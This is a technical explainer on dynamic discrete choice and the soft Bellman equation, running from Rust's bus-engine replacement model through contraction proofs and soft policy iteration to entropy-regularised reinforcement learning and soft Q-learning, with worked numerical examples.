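Suppose the owner's new machine has a hidden fault that adds 3 to this month's cost. If there are no other shocks, the values from the earlier table apply, and replacing the machine now is worth −25.79.

If the fault disappears after a month, keeping the machine costs 3 now and leaves the owner with a sound used machine, worth −24.21. The total is −3 + 0.9 × (−24.21) = −24.79, so the owner keeps the machine.

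If the fault lasts until the owner replaces the machine, a machine kept today will be used and faulty next month. Replacing it then will be worth −25.79 and keeping it −27.21, so the owner will replace it. Keeping the machine today is therefore worth −3 + 0.9 × (−25.79) = −26.21, and the owner does better by replacing it now.

The cost this month is the same in both cases, but the decisions differ. With a lasting fault, the expected value of next month after keeping a new machine is −24.21 if the machine is sound and −25.79 if it is faulty. The step that removed ε from the expectation fails because next month's shocks now depend on this month's, with density g(ε'|s',ε,a). Q(new, keep) is therefore no longer a single number, and the analyst has to put the shocks back into the state.

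The same step fails if today's shocks affect next month's observed state. For example, Zurcher might assign a bus with a suspicious noise to short routes, so that it gathers fewer miles. Rust knew that the company moved its older buses to charter work and low-mileage routes, and he conceded that treating mileage as outside Zurcher's control was not strictly correct.

If buses differ in lasting ways that the data don't record, past decisions about a bus help to predict the next one. For example, a bus that has gone 300,000 miles without a new engine probably has a better engine than its mileage suggests. Rust used this idea in 1987 to test conditional independence. He added last month's decision to the logit formula as an extra explanatory variable, whose coefficient should be zero if the assumption holds. With β = 0.9999, a result as extreme as the one he found would arise by chance about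 15% of the time for the 1975 GMC buses, 0.4% of the time for the three newer groups, and four times in a million for all the buses together. The data were therefore consistent with the assumption only for the 1975 buses.

Rust suspected that permanent differences between buses in the same group caused the rejections, and he suggested sorting the buses into more uniform groups. But the test can't isolate conditional independence from the rest of the model. With β = 0, it rejected conditional independence for the 1975 buses as well, so a wrong assumption about how far ahead Zurcher looked can also cause a rejection.

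Keane and Wolpin deal with lasting differences by dividing people into a small number of hidden types, each with its own fixed abilities. Among people of the same type, the remaining shocks satisfy conditional independence, so the analyst solves a separate dynamic problem for each type and averages the likelihoods. Llull notes that this multiplies the computation by the number of types, and that the analyst can no longer estimate the transitions and the preferences in separate steps, because a person's whole history carries information about their type. The types also can't be independent of the first observed state, because a 16-year-old's years of schooling already reflect ability.

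### The extreme-value assumption

So far the shocks may have any continuous distribution with a finite mean, and the integral in the equation for V(s) remains. Rust removes it by assuming independent Gumbel shocks with mean zero, so that the expected maximum in each state is the log-sum-exp of the values:

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ).

Replacing Q(s,a) with its definition gives an equation in V alone:

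V(s) = σ log Σ exp( [ r(s,a) + β Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s') ] / σ ),

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. This is the soft Bellman equation. In Rust's version, with σ = 1 and EV as the unknown, it is

EV(s,a) = Σ p(s'|s,a) log Σ exp( r(s',a') + β EV(s',a') ).

The shocks enter these formulas only through their scale σ. If the shocks have location zero instead, as in Llull's version, the constant σγ_E is added every month. This raises V(s) by σγ_E/(1 − β) in every state, so the choices do not change. For σ = 1, the increase is 5.77 when β = 0.9 and 5,772 when β = 0.9999.

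If the shocks are normal instead, Q(s,a) still exists and the state still excludes ε, but the integral remains. Keane and Wolpin's model has five actions with correlated normal shocks, so it needs a five-dimensional integral for each type at every combination of schooling and work experience.

Dropping the Gumbel distribution therefore slows each step, while dropping conditional independence makes the problem itself larger. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models* names the models that depart from Rust's assumptions after Zvi Eckstein, Keane and Wolpin, and warns that shocks correlated across choices or over time can make models much more complex to solve and estimate. Rawat and Rust call the Gumbel and conditional independence assumptions restrictive and say they are made to save computation. Bayesian methods introduced in 2009 can relax both by simulating the hidden shocks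 together with the unknown parameters, and other methods allow for serial correlation, but Rawat and Rust still find these burdensome.

### The static formula with a different value inside

Under all three assumptions, the choice probabilities are

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/σ).

This is McFadden's static formula with Q in place of the one-period reward. The odds between two actions show what has changed:

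log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = [ r(s,a) − r(s,b) + β( EV(s,a) − EV(s,b) ) ] / σ.

If the action does not affect the next state, so that p(s'|s,a) is the same for every a, then EV(s,a) and EV(s,b) are equal and cancel. This leaves only the rewards, as in the static model. Someone who chooses between two trains each morning, without affecting tomorrow's trains, should pick the one with the larger r(s,a) + ε(a) however much they care about the future, so their choices contain no information about β.

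For Zurcher the two terms do differ, because replacing an engine resets its mileage to zero. Rust estimated his model with β = 0.9999 and with β = 0, which gives the future no weight. For the 1975 buses, with running costs linear in mileage, the forward-looking model fits slightly better, and the difference is borderline significant (p = 0.053). The advantage almost disappears if costs can be cubic in mileage, so the fit is weak evidence that he looked ahead.

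The estimated costs are more informative. Without the future term, running costs in units of σ have to rise about 31 times as steeply with mileage to account for the same replacements. The monthly chance of replacement then passes 20% at 450,000 miles, compared with about 7% in the forward-looking model. Rust showed Zurcher several curves of replacement probability against mileage and asked which best described his practice. Zurcher chose the ones that level off at 7 or 8% after 350,000 miles and said that maintenance costs rise very slowly with mileage.

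## What is the soft Bellman equation, and how does its solution behave?

The soft Bellman equation replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation with a log-sum-exp. Each equation has exactly one solution, which repeated substitution finds. The log-sum-exp is smooth, whereas the maximum has a kink wherever the best action changes. The soft solution therefore varies smoothly with costs and prices, and Newton's method applies directly to the soft equation.

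### Three forms

The definitions already given link the three unknowns:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β EV(s,a),

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ),

EV(s,a) = Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s').

Each quantity depends on only one of the others, so the definitions form a loop. Starting from any of the three and substituting the other two gives an equation with a single unknown. For V it is the equation derived from Rust's assumptions,

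V(s) = σ log Σ exp( [ r(s,a) + β Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s') ] / σ ).

For Q it is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s'|s,a) σ log Σ exp(Q(s',a')/σ).

For EV it is Rust's version with a general σ,

EV(s,a) = Σ p(s'|s,a) σ log Σ exp( [ r(s',a') + β EV(s',a') ] / σ ).

Anyone who has solved one of these equations gets the other two unknowns from the definitions, with nothing further to solve.

V has one number per state, while Q and EV have one per state and action, so V is the smallest problem for an analyst who knows the transition probabilities. The Q form suits algorithms that work without those probabilities, because its average over next states is outside the logarithm. Kang notes that a single observed next state then gives an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side. In the V form the average is inside the exponentials, and replacing it with one observed next state per action gives an estimate that is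 too high on average.

### A machine with two states

The following machine is simpler than the one in the first example. It is either new or worn, and its owner has mean-zero Gumbel shocks with σ = 1 and a discount factor of β = 0.9. Keeping a new machine earns 1 this month, and next month the machine is new or worn with probability 0.5 each. Keeping a worn machine earns nothing and leaves it worn. Replacing the machine costs 1 in either state and provides a new one next month. So

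Q(new, keep) = 1 + 0.45 V(new) + 0.45 V(worn),

Q(worn, keep) = 0.9 V(worn),

Q(new, replace) = Q(worn, replace) = −1 + 0.9 V(new).

These are two equations in V(new) and V(worn), but one unknown is enough. Let d = V(new) − V(worn). Every Q is then 0.9 V(worn) plus a term that contains only d. Adding the same number to every Q in a state adds that number to the log-sum-exp, so

V(new) = 0.9 V(worn) + log( exp(1 + 0.45d) + exp(−1 + 0.9d) ),

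V(worn) = 0.9 V(worn) + log( 1 + exp(−1 + 0.9d) ).

Subtracting the second line from the first removes V(worn):

d = log( exp(1 + 0.45d) + exp(−1 + 0.9d) ) − log( 1 + exp(−1 + 0.9d) ).

Repeated substitution from d = 0 gives 0.814, 0.976, 0.996 and 0.998, the last of which is the solution to three decimals. The equation for V(worn) then becomes 0.1 V(worn) = log(1 + exp(−0.102)), so V(worn) = 6.435 and V(new) = 7.433.

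| State | Q(s, keep) | Q(s, replace) | V(s) | Probability of keeping | Hard V(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 7.240 | 5.689 | 7.433 | 0.825 | 3.793 |
| Worn | 5.791 | 5.689 | 6.435 | 0.525 | 2.414 |

The last column shows the solution to the hard Bellman equation for the same machine. Without shocks, the owner always keeps a new machine and always replaces a worn one.

### Why there is only one solution

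Let T be the rule that takes a list of values, one per state, and returns the right-hand side of the V form. Raising any values in the list never lowers a value in the result, and adding a number c to every value in the list adds βc to every value in the result. Aguirregabiria and Mira (1999), in *Swapping the Nested Fixed Point Algorithm*, point out that these two properties, known as Blackwell's conditions, are enough to make T a contraction, meaning that it brings any two lists closer together.

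To see why, take two lists V and W, and let Δ be the largest difference between them in any state. Then W is at most V + Δ in every state. Applying T to both sides gives

T(W) ≤ T(V + Δ) = T(V) + βΔ.

The same argument with V and W exchanged gives T(V) ≤ T(W) + βΔ, so the largest difference between T(V) and T(W) is at most βΔ. If V and W both solved the equation, T would leave them unchanged, and Δ would be at most βΔ. That is possible only if Δ = 0, so there cannot be two solutions. A solution exists because applying T repeatedly to any starting list changes the values by amounts that shrink geometrically, so the sequence converges to one.

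The proof depends on measuring the distance between two lists of values by their largest difference. Rawat and Rust state the contraction property for Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences, but the property can fail for that distance. Suppose there are two states, and both always lead to the first. If two lists of values differ by 1 in the first state and agree in the second, then after one substitution with β = 0.9 they differ by 0.9 in both states, and the Euclidean distance grows from 1 to about 1.27.

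The factor β also determines how fast repeated substitution converges. When β = 0.9, each further decimal digit takes about 22 substitutions, since 0.9²² is 0.098. At β = 0.9999, the value Rust used for Zurcher, each digit takes about 23,000.

In the machine example, the single equation in d needed only four steps, but the level of V, the part common to all states, converges slowly. Rawat and Rust explain that adding a constant C to the true solution makes the two sides of the Bellman equation differ by only (1 − β)C. At β = 0.9999, if the values in every state are all off by the same 1,000, the two sides differ by only 0.1. In general, the error in V can be as large as the difference between the two sides divided by 1 − β.

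Choices depend only on differences between values, so an analyst who needs only the choice probabilities can ignore the level of the values. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 method by Hoang Nguyen that trains a neural network to approximate the values. It subtracts the discrepancy in one reference state from that in every other state and minimises the resulting differences, which makes the level irrelevant. This is a version of relative value iteration, an older technique for problems without discounting.

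### How far is the soft value above the hard value?

In a single choice with K actions, the log-sum-exp lies between the maximum and the maximum plus σ log K. Let V₀ be the hard solution and D the largest amount by which the soft value exceeds it in any state. In each state,

V(s) ≤ hard right-hand side at V + σ log K ≤ V₀(s) + βD + σ log K.

The first step replaces the log-sum-exp with its upper bound. The second uses the fact that V is at most V₀ + D everywhere, and raising every future value by D raises the hard right-hand side by βD. In the state where the excess is largest, this gives D ≤ βD + σ log K, and so

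D ≤ σ log K / (1 − β).

For the other side, let e be the smallest value of V(s) − V₀(s). The log-sum-exp is at least the maximum, so the same steps give e ≥ βe, and e can't be negative. Together,

V₀(s) ≤ V(s) ≤ V₀(s) + σ log K / (1 − β).

Q contains next month's value multiplied by β, so the corresponding upper limit for Q is βσ log K/(1 − β). *From Convex Optimization to MDPs* (2021), a review of solution methods, incorrectly gives this smaller limit for V. For example, a single state with two identical actions and zero reward has a hard value of 0. With β = 0.9 and σ = 1, its soft value satisfies V = log 2 + 0.9V, so V = 6.931. This equals the upper limit for V and exceeds the review's limit of 6.238.

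As σ goes to zero, the upper limit goes to V₀, so the soft solution converges to the hard one. For the machine:

| σ | V(new) | V(worn) | Largest possible excess over the hard value | Probability of keeping, new | Probability of keeping, worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.793 | 2.414 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.821 | 2.448 | 0.693 | 1.000 | 0.086 |
| 0.5 | 4.955 | 3.777 | 3.466 | 0.950 | 0.470 |
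| 1 | 7.433 | 6.435 | 6.931 | 0.825 | 0.525 |

The actual excess is well below the limit, because the limit is reached only if all the actions are equally good in every state.

The last column shows that the soft solution is more than the hard solution with noise added. Without shocks, the owner always replaces a worn machine. With σ = 1, the owner keeps it slightly more often than not, even though the average shock is zero. This happens because the shocks are worth more when the machine is worn. The two actions then have nearly equal values, so the shock often decides which is better, and the owner gains from seeing it before choosing. This reduces the advantage of having a new machine from 1.379 to 0.998. Discounted by one month, that advantage is worth 0.898, which is less than the price of 1. The owner is more likely to keep a worn machine than replace it once σ exceeds about 0.65.

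The soft value can also lie below the hard one if the model treats randomness differently. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) studies a problem with finitely many periods and a penalty for departing from a fixed reference policy ρ. The penalty is σ times the average of log(π(a|s)/ρ(a|s)). The value is then at most the hard value, and lower by no more than σH log(1/p_min), where H is the number of periods left and p_min is the smallest probability in ρ. If ρ gives each of K actions the probability 1/K, the value of a state is the log-sum-exp minus σ log K. The solution therefore differs from the one above only by a constant in each period, and the choice probabilities are the same.

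### Constants that accumulate

Shocks with location zero raise V in every state by a constant C. This constant satisfies C = σγ_E + βC, so it equals the σγ_E/(1 − β) mentioned earlier. Q contains next month's V but not this month's shock, so it rises by only βC. For the machine, V rises by 5.772 and Q by 5.195. The new values are 13.205 and 12.207, and d and the choice probabilities are unchanged.

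Comparing published values requires checking whether they include this constant. Aguirregabiria and Mira, for example, keep Euler's constant in their formula for the average shock of a chosen action, so their values contain the whole sum C.

The constant does affect choices if one of the actions ends the problem. Someone who leaves an industry for good receives no later shocks from it. With uncentred shocks, staying would therefore bring an extra σγ_E in every later month, and the model would predict too much staying.

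Choices reveal values only in units of σ, so econirl's documentation page *Soft Bellman and DDC-MaxEnt Equivalence* treats the scale as a normalisation too. The econirl software estimates both kinds of model.

Large constants cause trouble in a computer even when they cancel on paper. The usual 64-bit number format can't hold anything above about exp(709.8). The machine would exceed this at σ = 0.005, where Q(new, keep)/σ is about 759. Large negative values cause the opposite problem: every exponential rounds to zero, and the logarithm of their sum is undefined. The remedy is to subtract the largest value, M = max Q(s,a), before taking exponentials and add it back afterwards:

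V(s) = M + σ log Σ exp( (Q(s,a) − M)/σ ).

Every exponent is now zero or less, and the largest term in the sum is exactly 1. Terms far below the maximum may still round to zero, but they contribute almost nothing. Subtracting the same maximum from the exponents in the numerator and denominator of the logit formula gives the choice probabilities.

### The slope of the equation

Suppose V(s') rises by a small amount δ. Then Q(s,a) rises by βp(s'|s,a)δ for each action, and the log-sum-exp rises by the average of these increases, weighted by π(a|s). So the derivative of T in state s with respect to V(s') is

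β Σ π(a|s) p(s'|s,a),

where the sum runs over actions. Without the β, this is the probability of moving from s to s' under the choice probabilities π. Let P be the matrix of these probabilities. The derivative of T is then βP. For the machine, P is as follows.

| From | To new | To worn |
|---|---|---|
| New | 0.587 | 0.413 |
| Worn | 0.475 | 0.525 |

This matrix explains why d converged quickly. An error in V that is the same in both states is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, because each row of P adds up to 1. An error in the difference between the two states' values is multiplied by 0.9 × (0.587 − 0.475), about 0.10, at each step.

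Each row of βP adds up to β, which is below 1. The matrix I − βP, where I is the identity matrix, therefore always has an inverse,

(I − βP)⁻¹ = I + βP + β²P² + …,

and each row of the inverse adds up to 1/(1 − β). Rust used this fact to prove that the solution is a differentiable function of the parameters. Let θ be a parameter of the rewards, such as the price of a replacement, and suppose the transition probabilities don't depend on it. Differentiating both sides of the V form gives

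∂V/∂θ = g + βP ∂V/∂θ, so ∂V/∂θ = (I − βP)⁻¹ g,

where g(s) is the average of ∂r(s,a)/∂θ over the actions, weighted by π(a|s). The derivative of the value is therefore the expected discounted sum of the changes in reward along the path, with the choice probabilities held at their current level. For the price of a replacement, it is minus the expected discounted number of replacements.

For the machine, that number is 2.99 when new and 3.32 when worn. A price increase from 1 to 1.1 should therefore lower V(new) by about 0.299 and V(worn) by about 0.332. Solving the equation again at the higher price gives slightly smaller falls of 0.293 and 0.327, because the owner replaces the machine less often as the price rises.

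Unlike the soft value, the hard value has a kink at a price of about 1.64. Below that price, the owner without shocks replaces every worn machine, and V(worn) falls by 3.79 for each unit increase in price. Above it, the owner never replaces a worn machine, so the price no longer affects V(worn).

### Newton's method and soft policy iteration

Newton's method solves an equation by replacing it with its linear approximation at the current guess, solving that, and starting again from the answer. Let U be the current guess, and let π and P be the choice probabilities and transition matrix calculated from it. The linear approximation to V = T(V) is

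V = T(U) + βP(V − U).

The linear terms simplify because of an identity from the single choice: Q(s,a) − σ log π(a|s) has the same value for every action, the log-sum-exp. Averaging it over the actions with weights π(a|s) therefore gives T(U) in state s:

T(U)(s) = Σ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) − σ log π(a|s) + β Σ p(s'|s,a) U(s') ].

The last term, averaged over actions, is βPU, which cancels the −βPU in the linear approximation. What remains is

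V(s) = Σ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) − σ log π(a|s) + β Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s') ].

This is the value of following the policy π forever if each action gives a reward of r(s,a) − σ log π(a|s). The term −σ log π(a|s) is the average shock of the chosen action.

Each Newton step thus computes the choice probabilities from the current values, then solves a system of linear equations to find the value of following those probabilities permanently. Economists call this soft, or smooth, policy iteration. The hard version, which Ronald Howard introduced in 1960, has the same two parts but uses a deterministic policy and no added term. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the general form of the second part, in which the value of a fixed policy is an ordinary value with a modified expected reward. The modification depends on the policy, so the analyst has to recompute it in every round.

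For the machine, starting with values of zero in both states, the method gives:

| Round | Probability of keeping, new | Probability of keeping, worn | V(new) | V(worn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 6.902 | 5.800 |
| 2 | 0.818 | 0.502 | 7.427 | 6.428 |
| 3 | 0.825 | 0.525 | 7.433 | 6.435 |

The third round is within 0.00001 of the exact solution, while simple substitution would take about 130 steps to get that close. From the first round on, the values rise towards the solution. They never exceed it because each round computes the value of a particular policy, and no policy can be worth more than the best one.

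Near the solution, the error after a round is roughly proportional to the square of the error before it. The constant follows from two facts already at hand. The rows of (I − βP)⁻¹ add up to 1/(1 − β), and the second derivative of the log-sum-exp along any direction is a variance under π divided by σ. Hence

new error ≤ β² / (2σ(1 − β)) × (old error)²,

where the error is the largest in any state. The limit does not depend on the number of states. It becomes useless as σ approaches zero, because the log-sum-exp then bends ever more sharply towards the kink of the maximum.

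Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap between Newton-Raphson Method and Regularized Policy Iteration*, prove the equivalence with Newton's method for a class of smoothed maximums that includes the log-sum-exp, and believe they are the first to establish the connection formally. For the log-sum-exp, though, *From Convex Optimization to MDPs* credits Kamanchi and colleagues with using this connection in 2019 to prove that soft policy iteration converges. Rust had proposed solving the EV form by Newton's method in 1985.

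Li and colleagues also show that if one substitutes M times into the valuation equation with π held fixed, instead of solving the linear system exactly, the error shrinks by a factor of about β^M per round. M = 1 is simple substitution. With β = 0.9, M = 22 adds roughly one correct decimal digit per round.

Aguirregabiria and Mira derive the related property that, at the solution, the derivative of a policy's value with respect to its choice probabilities is zero. Small errors in the probabilities therefore have very small effects on the values. If the machine's owner kept a worn machine with probability 0.5 instead of 0.525, V(worn) would fall by less than 0.007, and half that error would reduce it by about a quarter as much.

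A Newton round takes more arithmetic than a substitution because it requires solving a linear system. With |S| states and |A| actions, Rawat and Rust estimate that a substitution takes on the order of |A||S|² operations and solving the system takes on the order of |S|³. For Zurcher's 90 mileage bands and two actions, that is 16,200 and 729,000 operations, so one round takes about as much arithmetic as 45 substitutions. This is worthwhile when each digit of accuracy would otherwise take 23,000 substitutions. According to Aguirregabiria and Mira, Rust's own algorithm begins with substitutions and then switches to policy iteration.

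The choice between substitution and Newton's method once distorted a comparison of estimators. In 2012 Che-Lin Su and Kenneth Judd reported that their estimator, which maximizes the likelihood with the Bellman equation as a constraint, was much faster than Rust's. Rawat and Rust attribute this result to Su and Judd's use of substitution alone to solve the inner problem in Rust's method. They write that the two estimators take roughly the same time when Newton's method is used, and that Rust's is faster on test problems with large samples.

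## Why does an entropy bonus lead to the same equation?

In the econometric derivation, the log-sum-exp comes from payoffs that the analyst can't see. An agent without these hidden payoffs has the same Bellman equation if it gets an entropy bonus, which is larger when its choices are spread more evenly. The bonus equals the average hidden payoff that the agent in the econometric model gets, so both agents face the same trade-off.

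### The entropy-regularised objective

Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948 as a measure of uncertainty. For choice probabilities π(a) over K actions, it is

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

where 0 log 0 counts as zero. Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, log K, when all the actions are equally likely. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.325.

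An agent with an entropy-regularised objective chooses a policy to maximise the expected value of

Σ βᵗ [ r(s_t,a_t) + σH(π(·|s_t)) ],

where the sum runs over periods t and π(·|s) is the whole list of choice probabilities in state s. To regularise a problem is to add a term that makes its solution smoother or unique. Unlike an ordinary reward, this term depends on the probabilities with which the agent chooses as well as on the state.

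### A single choice

Suppose again that there is one state and that each action has a known value Q(a). The agent maximises

Σ π(a)Q(a) − σ Σ π(a) log π(a)

subject to Σ π(a) = 1. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint, the derivative with respect to π(a) is zero when

Q(a) − σ log π(a) − σ − λ = 0,

and so

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/σ) × exp(−1 − λ/σ).

The second factor is the same for every action. Since the probabilities add up to 1, it must be 1/S, where S = Σ exp(Q(a)/σ), which gives the logit formula. Every action has a positive probability at the maximum, because the slope of the entropy bonus becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. The objective is strictly concave, so this maximum is unique.

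Taking logs of the solution gives Q(a) − σ log π(a) = σ log S for every action. The average of the left-hand side over the actions is the objective itself, so

max over π of [ Σ π(a)Q(a) + σH(π) ] = σ log Σ exp(Q(a)/σ) = L.

This is the variational formula for the log-sum-exp. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, use an identity that confirms it without calculus. For any other probabilities p(a),

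Σ p(a)Q(a) + σH(p) = L − σ Σ p(a) log(p(a)/π(a)).

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from π, which is never negative and is zero only when p = π. The agent loses σ times this divergence by choosing with probabilities p instead of π.

For the earlier example with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1 and σ = 1, the totals are as follows.

| Choice probabilities | Average value | Entropy | Total |
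|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One third each | 0 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| Logit (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) | 0.575 | 0.832 | 1.408 |

The last total is the expected maximum that a person with Gumbel shocks gets from the same three actions.

### Many states

In a dynamic problem, today's probabilities affect today's expected reward, today's bonus and the next state, and nothing else. The Bellman recursion is therefore

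V(s) = max over π(·|s) of [ Σ π(a|s)( r(s,a) + β Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s') ) + σH(π(·|s)) ].

The expression in round brackets is Q(s,a), so each state poses the single-choice problem again. Its solution is

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ),

which, with the definition of Q, is the soft Bellman equation.

No policy is worth more than V. Let U be the value of any fixed policy, including the entropy bonus. Choosing the best probabilities for one period and then returning to that policy is worth T(U), where T is the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation, so U ≤ T(U). Because T preserves order, applying it repeatedly gives U ≤ T(U) ≤ T(T(U)) and so on. This sequence converges to V, so U ≤ V. The logit policy attains V. *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks* (Mai and Jaillet, 2020) notes that earlier work had recognised the match with logit dynamic discrete choice for a finite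 number of periods, and extends it to an infinite horizon.

The agent also plans for the entropy it will collect later. Haarnoja and colleagues contrast this with Boltzmann exploration, an older rule that solves the hard Bellman equation and then applies the logit formula to the resulting Q. For the two-state machine with σ = 1, Boltzmann exploration keeps a worn machine with probability 0.440, while the entropy-regularised owner keeps it with probability 0.525. The two options are nearly equal when the machine is worn, so the entropy bonus is 0.692 a month, against 0.464 with a new machine. An owner who counts future bonuses is therefore more willing to keep a worn machine. Starting with a new machine, the Boltzmann rule earns 7.364 in total rewards and bonuses, slightly less than the optimal 7.433.

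### Why the two routes meet

If a person's shocks are Gumbel with mean zero, the shock of the action they choose is worth σH(π) on average, which equals the agent's entropy bonus. The person and the agent therefore get the same total expected value if they choose actions with the same probabilities. For the two models to coincide, the agent must also choose those probabilities.

A person who sees the shocks can follow any rule for picking an action, not only the best one. Let p(a) be the probability that the rule picks action a, and let B(p) be the highest average shock the person can get from any rule with those probabilities. Someone who always picks the first action gets its shock whatever it is, so the average is zero. Someone who picks each of three actions a third of the time can do so by always taking the one with the largest shock, which averages log 3 = 1.099 when σ = 1. In both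 cases, B(p) equals the entropy of p.

The person's problem then splits into two steps: find the best rule for each p, then choose p to maximise

Σ p(a)Q(a) + B(p).

This is the problem of the agent with the bonus, provided that B(p) = σH(p) for every p.

To prove that, let W(Q) be the expected maximum of Q(a) + ε(a). No rule can earn more than this, so every rule with probabilities p collects an average shock of at most W(Q) − Σ p(a)Q(a). This limit holds for every possible list of values Q, including values that the person doesn't face. The lowest limit is the one that binds:

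B(p) = min over Q of [ W(Q) − Σ p(a)Q(a) ].

A rule reaches the lowest limit, because for some Q the best rule picks the actions with exactly the probabilities p. For Gumbel shocks, that list is Q(a) = σ log p(a). Its log-sum-exp is σ log Σ p(a) = 0, which leaves B(p) = −σ Σ p(a) log p(a) = σH(p). (If some probabilities are zero, the same result holds in the limit.)

Mathematicians call −B the convex conjugate, or Legendre–Fenchel transform, of W. The function W is convex, because it is an average of maximums. A convex function is the highest of its own tangent planes. The slopes of a tangent plane to W are choice probabilities, and its height at Q = 0 is B of those probabilities. Taking the highest plane at each Q therefore recovers W:

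W(Q) = max over p of [ Σ p(a)Q(a) + B(p) ].

For Gumbel shocks, this is the variational formula. The log-sum-exp and −σ times the entropy are conjugates, so we can derive either one from the other.

### How much of a value is entropy?

Rawat and Rust split Q into a part from observed rewards and a part from unobserved ones. The same can be done for V. With the choice probabilities fixed at the solution, let V_r(s) be the expected discounted sum of rewards and V_H(s) the expected discounted sum of bonuses. Each solves a linear system:

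V_r(s) = Σ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + β Σ p(s'|s,a) V_r(s') ],

V_H(s) = σH(π(·|s)) + β Σ π(a|s) Σ p(s'|s,a) V_H(s').

For the two-state machine with σ = 1:

| State | Average reward this month | Entropy this month | V_r(s) | V_H(s) | V(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.650 | 0.464 | 1.853 | 5.580 | 7.433 |
| Worn | −0.475 | 0.692 | 0.601 | 5.834 | 6.435 |

Three quarters of the value of a new machine comes from entropy or, for an owner with hidden payoffs, from shocks.

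If the designer cares only about r and uses the bonus as a device, the soft policy loses reward. It earns 1.853 from a new machine, while the hard solution earns 3.793. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, prove a limit on this loss. For an entropy bonus the limit is σ log K/(1 − β), which also limits the gap between soft and hard values. Here the loss is 1.940, against a limit of 6.931. With σ = 0.1, the loss is only about 0.07, against a limit of 0.693. An owner whose shocks are real payoffs loses nothing, because the 5.580 from the shocks is worth as much as any other payoff.

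### Soft Q-learning

In ordinary Q-learning, the agent takes action a in state s, receives r(s,a), observes the next state s' and moves its estimate of Q(s,a) part of the way towards a target:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r(s,a) + β max over a' of Q(s',a') − Q(s,a) ],

where the step size α lies between 0 and 1. Soft Q-learning replaces the maximum with the log-sum-exp:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r(s,a) + β σ log Σ exp(Q(s',a')/σ) − Q(s,a) ].

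Suppose the agent runs the two-state machine with σ = 1 and starts with every estimate at zero. It keeps a new machine, earns 1 and finds the machine worn. The target is 1 + 0.9 log 2 = 1.624, so with α = 0.1 its estimate of Q(new, keep) rises from 0 to 0.162. Once all the estimates are correct, the target is about 7.69 if the machine stays new and 6.79 if it wears out. These average 7.24, the correct Q(new, keep), so the updates leave the estimate unchanged on average.

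Haarnoja and colleagues define the soft Q as today's reward plus the discounted rewards and entropy bonuses from the next period onwards. Q(s,a) leaves out today's bonus because it values an action the agent has already picked, while the bonus depends on the probabilities of all the available actions. The econometric Q also leaves out today's shock, which enters when the person compares the actions. In both cases, V includes the missing term. With a new machine, the average of Q over the two actions, weighted by their choice probabilities, is 6.969, and adding the month's entropy of 0.464 gives V(new) = 7.433.

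#### Continuous actions

The robots in the 2017 paper have continuous actions, so the sum inside the logarithm becomes an integral. Haarnoja and colleagues estimate it by drawing actions from a distribution q and averaging exp(Q(s',a')/σ)/q(a'). If q is the logit policy, this ratio is the same for every action, so a single draw gives the exact integral. For any other q, the logarithm of the sample average is too low on average, because the logarithm is concave. A second neural network learns to produce actions with approximately the logit probabilities, because there is no direct way to sample from the logit policy for a general Q.

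Rawat and Rust credit Haarnoja and colleagues with showing that soft Q-learning converges with probability 1, but the theorem in the 2017 paper covers only exact updates of every state and action, with no sampling and no neural network. For a finite table of values, the usual convergence proof for Q-learning uses the contraction property, which the soft update shares. That proof does not extend to the neural networks used in the paper's experiments.

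#### What the entropy was for

The bonus was mainly meant to help with exploration. Q-learning usually explores by picking a random action with some small probability, but Rawat and Rust point out that the agent then follows a different policy from the one it is trying to learn. With the bonus, the agent can explore by following the policy it is learning.

Haarnoja and colleagues also wanted the agent to keep several good plans open. They compared soft Q-learning with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method that learns one action per state. In one simulation, a snake earned a reward for swimming quickly in either direction, with a large extra reward beyond a finish line on one side. The snake ended up swimming toward the finish line in all the soft Q-learning runs and 80% of the DDPG runs. In another, a four-legged robot had to get through a maze with two passages that looked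 alike at first, one of them blocked. It succeeded in all the soft Q-learning runs and 60% of the DDPG runs. They built both tasks so that committing early would be a mistake, so the results show that the entropy bonus can prevent this failure but not how often it matters elsewhere.

Robots pretrained with the entropy bonus to walk in any direction also learned to walk down particular hallways faster than robots trained from scratch with DDPG. Pretraining with DDPG worked poorly for the same tasks because the robot had learned to walk in only one arbitrary direction.

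### Entropy methods in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, entropy regularisation was a standard part of inverse reinforcement learning, where Rawat and Rust describe soft Q-learning as "now prevalent". Geist and colleagues had earlier listed several successful algorithms that use entropy or a KL penalty in reinforcement learning with a known reward. They place soft Q-learning and its 2018 successor, soft actor-critic, which trains a separate policy, in one family of approximate dynamic programming methods.

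Geist and colleagues proved the same limits on how errors build up in these algorithms as for methods without regularisation, "no better nor worse", and said that this does not explain the algorithms' good results in practice. They also showed that an agent can still learn the solution to the original problem if the bonus is replaced by a penalty for departing from its own previous policy, because the penalty disappears as the policy settles down.

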